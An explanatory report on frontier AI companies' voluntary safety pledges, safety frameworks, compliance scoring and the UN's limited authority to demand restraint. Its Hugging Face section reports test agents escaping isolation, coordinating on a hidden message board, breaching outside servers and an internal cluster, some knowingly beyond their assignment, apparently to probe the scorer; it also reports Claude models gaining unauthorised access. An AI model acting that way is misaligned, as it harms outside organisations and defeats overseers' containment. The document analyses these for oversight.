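# Frontier AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments and the UN's Calls for Restraint

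## What is a voluntary commitment, and what can the UN ask of a company?

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Since 2023, such companies have made public safety promises that no law required, including promises to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce. In 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing, senior UN officials pressed the companies and the states that host them for restraint and independent checks.

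The UN has no direct authority over a company, so what a UN call for restraint can achieve depends a good deal on what the company has already promised and on which part of the UN makes the call.

### Pledges, frameworks, codes and laws

Several companies sign a joint pledge, usually at a government's invitation. The White House obtained one in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. No regulator supervises these pledges, and the pressure to keep them comes mostly from the signatures being public. The wording has to be loose enough for competitors to agree on it.

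A frontier safety framework is a policy that a company writes for itself. In it, the company lists the model capabilities it treats as dangerous and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability (in cyberattack or biology, for example) at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Frameworks are far more specific than joint pledges, but the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold and can change the threshold. OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to review the incident under that framework with two of its own bodies, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

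A compliance code is a voluntary code that accompanies a law. The main example is the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but they must meet the duties in the EU's AI Act either way. Following the code is an accepted way to show regulators that they meet those duties, and developers that refuse to sign must show it some other way. Signing is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks.

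A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and an outside authority can punish a breach. Companies that break the AI Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) observed that the bans all concern how AI is used on people, and none limits what a system may be capable of. The Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the code of practice sets out the details of that requirement.

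The line between voluntary and binding commitments is not always clear. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds, but the state can seek civil penalties if the developer departs from its framework. US regulators can also pursue companies for deceiving consumers with false public statements, although it is unclear how far this would apply to promises about dangerous capabilities.

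### Which parts of the UN can address a company

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, heads the UN human rights office in Geneva. The UN General Assembly's *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), a resolution adopted in December 1993, sets out his powers. Under it he makes recommendations to UN bodies, reports every year, gives advice and technical help to states that ask for it, and holds a dialogue "with all Governments". He must also respect the domestic jurisdiction of states. The resolution does not mention companies. The closest it comes to a basis for appealing to an AI developer is a broad clause about playing an active role in preventing human rights violations throughout the world. He can write to a company, criticise it by name and publish his views, but he has no power to demand documents from it or enter its premises.

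Türk also lacks the backing of the United States, the government that matters most here. The General Assembly renewed his term in July 2026 by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions, and the United States voted against. The US representative warned of "consequences", according to the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights*. Washington has also cut funding for UN agencies and withdrawn from dozens of UN entities (Al-Monitor, 2026).

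The Human Rights Council, a separate body of 47 member states, cannot bind states either. But it appoints independent experts, called special procedures, who have the most direct formal channel to a company. In a standard passage of their letters, UN Special Procedures (2024) counted 60 thematic and country mandates and stated that the experts may raise allegations directly with governments and others, including companies. According to ISHR's *Special Procedures Handbook* (2025), a guide by a Geneva advocacy group, the experts receive information, often from civil society or the people affected, then write to set out the alleged violation and ask for clarification or action. The letters and any replies become public after 60 days.

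The experts sent 665 such letters in 2024, to 124 states and 145 non-state actors, according to their report to the UN Human Rights Council. The report put the reply rate for the period it covers at 46.62 per cent. A company that ignores a letter faces no consequence beyond publication of its failure to reply. But unlike a speech, a letter puts specific questions on the record with a date.

The Secretary-General can convene governments and companies, commission studies and propose new institutions. The UN Charter also lets him alert the Security Council to anything he thinks may threaten international peace. None of these actions obliges a state to do anything. On AI, António Guterres, who holds the post until December 2026, has most visibly used his power to convene, for instance at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

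All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are recommendations except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. In a climate vote in May 2026, for example, the Assembly overwhelmingly endorsed an opinion of the International Court of Justice despite American efforts to stop the measure. The resolution was nonbinding, as Arab News reported in *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026).

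Only the Security Council can impose obligations, and it imposes them on states. These obligations can still reach private firms through national law. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, required every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. States then wrote or tightened export controls, which exporters had to obey. The Council could in principle require states to impose testing or inspection on AI developers in the same way. But when Türk appealed to frontier developers in September 2026, he described them as based mainly in China and the United States, as The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reported. Both countries are permanent members of the Council, so either could veto such a resolution.

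### The Guiding Principles and due diligence

UN officials usually rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights when they tell a company what it should do. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted the principles as a special representative of the Secretary-General. The Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011 in resolution 17/4, according to the non-profit Shift's edition of the text. They apply to every state and every business, whatever its size, sector or ownership, so a new industry such as frontier AI is not exempt.

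The Principles begin with the state duty to protect. A state must protect people from abuse by others, including companies, through legislation, regulation and courts. This part mostly restates obligations states already have under human rights treaties.

The Principles deliberately use a different word for companies, "responsibility". A company should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any harm it is involved in, whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is linked to it through a supplier or customer. This expectation holds even where the local government asks for less. But it is a standard of conduct, and falling short of it does not by itself break the law. The UN's interpretive guide, *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights* (2011), adds that the emphasis on companies does not reduce the duty of states.

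The remaining part of the Principles concerns access to remedy. People whose rights a company has harmed should be able to seek a remedy through a court, a state complaints body, or a procedure that the company runs.

Human rights due diligence is how a company carries out its responsibility to respect human rights. The company first assesses the actual and potential harm its activities do to people's rights. It then acts on the findings, which means giving somebody the authority and budget to change a plan. It tracks whether the change worked and reports publicly on what it did. It repeats these steps for as long as the activity continues. If it cannot address every harm at once, it starts with the most severe, especially irreversible harm.

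For a frontier developer, due diligence overlaps with a safety framework. Under a framework, the developer starts with what the model can do, such as whether it can write working attack code. Due diligence starts with the people who might be harmed, such as the patients of a hospital whose records an agent could reach, and includes consulting them or those who can speak for them. It also covers harms that no capability threshold would catch, such as discrimination by a model with ordinary capabilities.

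UN bodies have gradually been extending the Principles to AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covered organisations that buy and use AI systems, and largely left out the training of new models. The UN human rights office's report of 18 June 2026 covers the whole life of an AI system and treats due diligence as its foundation, but according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, it mainly sets out what states must do. In his September appeal, Türk asked the developers themselves for due diligence.

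### Why nobody can enforce this against a developer

Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and companies are not parties. The Guiding Principles do not fill that gap, and their text includes an explicit caution against reading them as creating new obligations in international law. No UN court can hear a person's lawsuit against OpenAI, and no UN inspectorate has a right to examine its models. States have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights for more than a decade. Türk still supported those talks in November 2025, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge*.

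The Principles may matter more than their legal status suggests. In the same speech, Türk noted that courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies can be held accountable for human rights abuses. ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* reports that the Working Group saw states moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, so the voluntary standards may become law. But the cases Türk cited concerned companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices, which are far removed from training an AI model, and he complained that some governments were repealing laws that hold companies accountable. Whether through court rulings or legislation, enforcement falls to national institutions, while the UN supplies the standard and some public pressure.

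### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Much of what UN officials said to developers in the autumn of 2026 responded to one kind of event. The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find the upper limit of the models' abilities. The test environment gave the agents (copies of a model that carry out long tasks with software tools) no direct internet access, but they obtained it and broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Most of this was done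 by an internal research model. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so a promise that covered only public release would not have applied to it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reported no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models. Meanwhile, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI staff found the activity through an alert on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

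OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead anyway. OpenAI also found agents that refused.

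OpenAI and METR describe the motive slightly differently. In July, OpenAI said the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that the attack seemed primarily an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, because the agents could already produce the answers but mistakenly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's August account includes this point but still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver. Both organisations trace the trouble to tasks that agents could not solve honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

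OpenAI could have caught this earlier. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

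METR's findings deserve more weight than a company's account of itself, within limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment (though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits) and read around 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI tools that it said were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and could redact non-public information. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR also disclosed that it did not want to deter other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It did not check OpenAI's separate report, so the account of the missed warnings depends on OpenAI's own statements.

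The Next Web reported that fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve evidence, something no UN body could have required. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Gizmodo's *UN human rights chief says a handful of men have almost unlimited* connected both companies' cases with Türk's remarks to the Human Rights Council that September about AI that escapes its testing environment.

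## What did AI developers promise between 2023 and early 2026?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and its competitors had been making public safety promises for three years. The early promises were mainly to test models before release and tell the public what each model could do. In May 2024 companies went further and promised not to build or release a model at all in extreme cases. But each company sets its own thresholds for that promise, so it is hard to know what the promise means without reading the companies' frameworks.

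### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to a list of voluntary commitments. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

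The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

1. Red-team models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses, with both staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders.
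4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can tell when AI made a picture or recording.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it falls short and what people should not use it for.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

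The red-teaming promise is the most detailed. Companies agreed to check whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, helps people find and exploit software flaws, can control physical systems, or can copy itself. But the promise applied only to major public releases, so it did not require a company to test a model that only its own staff used.

The pledge's promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which it illustrates with GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether that frontier stays at its 2023 level or moves as models improve. If it moves, a company that releases the world's second most powerful model would not have to red-team it under the pledge.

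The commitments also leave open what happens after a bad test result. A company that found its model could help someone build a weapon would have to publish the finding, as far as it could do so responsibly, and could then release the model anyway. The Associated Press also pointed out at the time that some of the promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account (Fortune, 2023).

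The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text doesn't specify which country's regulations would count, so a company could perhaps argue that the EU's AI Act has already replaced some of the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. This was a wider group than the White House's, with companies from China, the United Arab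 Emirates, South Korea and France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated on 7 February 2025, adds 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, bringing the total to twenty.

The signatories restated all eight White House promises, nearly item for item, as existing best practice. They then agreed to three outcomes.

Most of the substantive commitments fall under the outcome on risk management. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain in writing how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches them. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks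 below the thresholds.

On accountability, signatories agreed to follow these steps, assign people and money to them, and keep their internal governance under review, but these commitments give outsiders no role.

Signatories agreed to publish how they carry out these commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and their compliance, so a company can satisfy this clause by stating that no outsiders take part.

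The promise to withhold a model is much stronger than anything in the White House text, and it covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, so a company with very high thresholds could keep the promise without ever withholding a model. The commitments limit this somewhat by requiring each company to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. They also say that outsiders' input should inform the choice. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said regulation would have to accompany the pledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

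The easiest promise to check was that each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published none, while IBM and Samsung had published related documents.

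### How a framework carries out the Seoul promise

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and companies began publishing them that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A few companies therefore already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, where many promised to publish them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks, most of which follow roughly the same steps.

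Developers promised to name the risks their models could pose. The risks they name most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation of people and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so it has no threshold for a model that can do AI research on its own.

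**The company sets a threshold.** It works out how an attacker could use a model to cause serious harm, and which steps the model would make easier. OpenAI has two levels for each risk: High, where a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical, where it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

Developers promised to test their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes common practice among the Forum's own members, the large American developers. They often test a model without safeguards to find its maximum ability, then with safeguards, and again shortly before release. To test for cyber risks, they set hacking puzzles, build simulated networks for the model to attack, or run trials comparing people with and without AI help.

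All of these tests have problems. A model may have seen the answers to a public puzzle during training, and a simulated network usually has nobody defending it. The Forum believes a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should weigh several kinds of evidence.

Developers promised to apply safeguards, including limits on who can use a model, software that blocks or detects misuse, and security for the model's weights. For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. For a model at the Critical level, it requires those safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

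The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI records its reasons, which draw on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and sometimes outside experts.

OpenAI's Astra model illustrates the whole process. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Acting on a capability that cannot be ruled out is cautious and sensible, given how unreliable the tests are, but OpenAI made both judgements itself.

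The frameworks match the Seoul text least closely on when to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six contained both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had signed a promise about developing *or* deploying, but their frameworks covered only halting deployment. Cohere, another original signatory, had neither. Anthropic has since changed its conditions for a pause, in the February 2026 version of its policy.

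Some promises are also firmer than others. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Amazon promises to apply "appropriate safeguards". xAI commits to very little, because its framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

### How companies define a dangerous cyber capability

The Frontier Model Forum listed its members' cyber thresholds side by side, as they stood in January 2026. The thresholds differ more than their shared terms suggest.

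A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

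A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind therefore has to estimate how many more attacks would happen, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than a list of hacking skills is, but it is much harder for an outsider to check, because two careful people could reach very different estimates.

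Meta defines its cyber thresholds by outcomes. These include automating, from start to finish, the compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice, and reliably finding and exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. Meta also lists widespread economic damage through scams and fraud, which the other companies' cyber thresholds do not mention.

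The Hugging Face breach could be classified differently under each of these three definitions. Agents ran their own code on dozens of servers, which might well count as an automated attack on reasonably hardened targets under OpenAI's High level. OpenAI had already placed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at that level. Under Meta's definition, the classification would depend largely on whether Hugging Face's security followed best practice. The breach exposed limited private data, but Google DeepMind would need to estimate what attackers could do with the same model.

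The Forum acknowledges some of the vagueness. Several thresholds depend on "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and the members have not agreed on what those words mean or on what counts as state-of-the-art security. Most thresholds concern help for people with little skill. Members focus less on state-backed hacking groups, although the Forum notes that these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception because its critical level includes help to a well-resourced expert attacker.

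*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. The first criticism still looks right, but the second now looks less convincing because, less than a year and a half after publishing that version, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

A more serious gap is that these cyber thresholds measure only what a model can do, not whether it would attack something nobody told it to attack. At Hugging Face, what the agents chose to do with their abilities was as much the problem as the abilities themselves. Some frameworks cover this separately, under headings such as loss of control or misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, has levels for loss of control but describes most of them as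 exploratory.

These thresholds may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No new version appeared among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November.

### The Hiroshima, Chinese, European and New Delhi instruments

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including managing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on its limits and securing it against theft. The governments addressed the code to developers in general, so it had no corporate signatories at launch. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, has collected voluntary reports from companies on how they apply the code.

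The code refers companies to the UN Guiding Principles, a reference that matters a good deal for the UN's later appeals. Under the code, companies should also not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but it sets no thresholds for deciding when a risk is substantial.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed their own pledge through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and study frontier risks. English-language accounts of the text mention no promise to withhold a model. Companies that signed only this pledge, such as DeepSeek, have therefore promised considerably less than Zhipu did at Seoul.

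The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For each large-scale risk, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, which keeps the company from running out of thresholds as its models improve. Signatories also agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

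METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, shows what compliance might look like. Its definition of a large-scale risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but a company following the sample would assess four categories of risk: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi commitments at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket taking part, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Under the first commitment, companies will help governments make policy by gathering evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’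 endorsed at global summit*. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) mentions jobs as one such policy area. The other commitment is to test models in more languages and local settings.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which seems to overstate them. Testing in more languages can reveal safety failures that English tests miss, but neither commitment addresses what a company should do about a dangerous model.

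| Instrument | Date | Signatories | Main subjects | Does it address withholding a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, 8 more in September 2023, then Apple | Red-teaming, security of weights, watermarks, public reports, research | No |
| Company safety frameworks | From September 2023 | 12 companies by December 2025 | Thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks | Often: 9 cover halting deployment and 8 cover halting development |
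| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | None at the start; companies may report to the OECD | Risk management, security, transparency, human rights | In general terms, with no thresholds |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Risk thresholds, accountability, transparency | Yes, for both development and deployment |
| Chinese industry commitments | December 2024 | 17 companies | Safety teams, red-teaming, data security, transparency | Apparently not |
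| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Most large Western developers, but not Meta | Large-scale risks, transparency, copyright | Yes, if the company finds the risks unacceptable |
| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | Frontier companies and Indian developers | Data on AI use, tests in more languages | No |

### What the pledges leave out

**Internal deployment.** Developers increasingly use their best models before anyone else does. The White House promises on testing and reporting apply to public releases, and the Seoul text does not specify whether "deploy" includes use by a company's own staff. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers externally deployed models and, "in some cases", internal use where a model might get around human oversight. The company's Preparedness Framework does apply internally, requiring security controls while a model at the High level is being developed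 and broader safeguards while one at the Critical level is being developed. In November 2026, well after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors their internal use.

**Training and testing.** Seoul signatories assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and each company decides when that is. The early joint pledges also set no standard for containing a model during testing, which may be the more important omission. To find a model's maximum ability, a developer has to run it with reduced safeguards, so following a framework can create the conditions in which the model is most dangerous. Frameworks generally assume that the test environment will contain the model. OpenAI was running this kind of test when its agents reached Hugging Face. The White House promise to secure model weights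 covers theft, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a model that breaks out.

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text mentions human rights. Both refer to societal risks, including discrimination and privacy in the White House text, but mostly as subjects for research and reporting. Companies did not promise to consult the people their models might affect.

Most frameworks focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, treats a risk as severe if it involves a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A model that helped a government track down a few dozen journalists could do terrible harm without reaching either figure. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover unlawful discrimination, though METR found no capability thresholds in either.

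Because of this narrow focus, a company can comply fully with its framework and still fall well short of the Guiding Principles. The focus is defensible, since a framework that covered every kind of harm would probably be too vague to stop any particular release, and companies could deal with discrimination or surveillance in other policies.

**Remedy.** The White House and Seoul texts include no help for people harmed by a model, though the White House promises include rewards for people who find flaws. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has an incident procedure that covers detection, investigation, containment and reports to the authorities. Users can report incidents through support tickets and forms, but the procedure has no step for compensating people who were harmed.

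Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a penalty for a company that breaks them or a procedure for removing it from the list of signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

The law is beginning to fill this gap, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. California can seek penalties when a large developer departs from its published framework, so the developer has a reason to weaken the promises in that framework or put stricter ones elsewhere. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, and it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The explicit promise to apply safeguards while a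 Critical model is still in development is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting.

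## Who checks the promises, and what have they found?

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 appointed anyone to check whether companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the White House pledges or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The Seoul text leaves reporting to the signatories. The British government publishes that text and the list of signatories, but the text does not make the government responsible for checking compliance. The OECD's reports on the Hiroshima code are not an independent check either, because the companies write them.

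Academics and non-profits have tried to check the promises, mostly by reading what companies publish. A few government bodies can see more, on very different terms.

### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 signatories using only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two team members separately scored each company on every question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

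The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but the results section gives 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets full marks by default in the detailed tables because it does not develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero produces the lower figure. Only five model developers earned any points. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got two out of three, and Amazon and Google each got one.

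Defaults also inflate the best result, the 92% average for watermarking. Half the signatories got full marks because they had no models that produced pictures or sound, and so nothing to watermark. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Without the watermarking questions, Anthropic would score 77% and OpenAI 81%, so the order at the top would not change.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Part of this gap is circular, because membership itself could earn a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Those two points account for less than seven percentage points of the gap, and the rest probably exists because bigger developers publish more about their models.

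A company can score low without having broken a promise. Only one of the eight commitments is a promise to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible. Some of the scored models may also never have fallen under the pledge. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than the industry frontier, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, but Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 regardless.

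The companies have also given their own accounts. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming and watermarking, but less of information sharing. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of the companies' claims. Meta, for instance, said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but they counted this only as public reporting. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, which gives outsiders specific claims to dispute.

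### OpenAI's 25 points

OpenAI's 83% consists of 25 points out of 30, and the evidence behind those points varies a lot in strength.

Some of the evidence is solid. OpenAI runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and anyone can test the program by submitting a report. The safety test results in OpenAI's published system card for o1, its flagship model at the time, show that it did report safety evaluations. OpenAI earned another point for giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before and after release, an arrangement the institute's parent agency had also announced.

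The points for protecting weights are based on weaker evidence. OpenAI earned one for creating secure research environments and one for AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources. In both cases the evidence is OpenAI's own description, and nobody outside the company tested whether either measure would stop a thief. OpenAI missed the third point because the team found no evidence of an insider threat programme, but the company might have one and prefer not to discuss it.

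Several other points could have gone either way. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for advancing safety research based on its Preparedness Framework, which is a company policy. They gave it no point for reporting limitations because the o1 system card discussed several safety problems but did not describe the model's limits comprehensively. They also gave no credit for a $2 million education fund that OpenAI had launched with Microsoft, reasoning that the fund was meant to explain what AI can do and not its nature, limitations or impact. Deciding three such points differently would change the total by ten percentage points.

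OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming because it tested its models internally, brought in outside experts and covered every risk on the White House list. None of these three criteria addressed containment during tests, the weakness that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed a different kind of promise, the companies' own safety frameworks. They took twelve companies' frameworks at face value and scored each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for limited information and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider".

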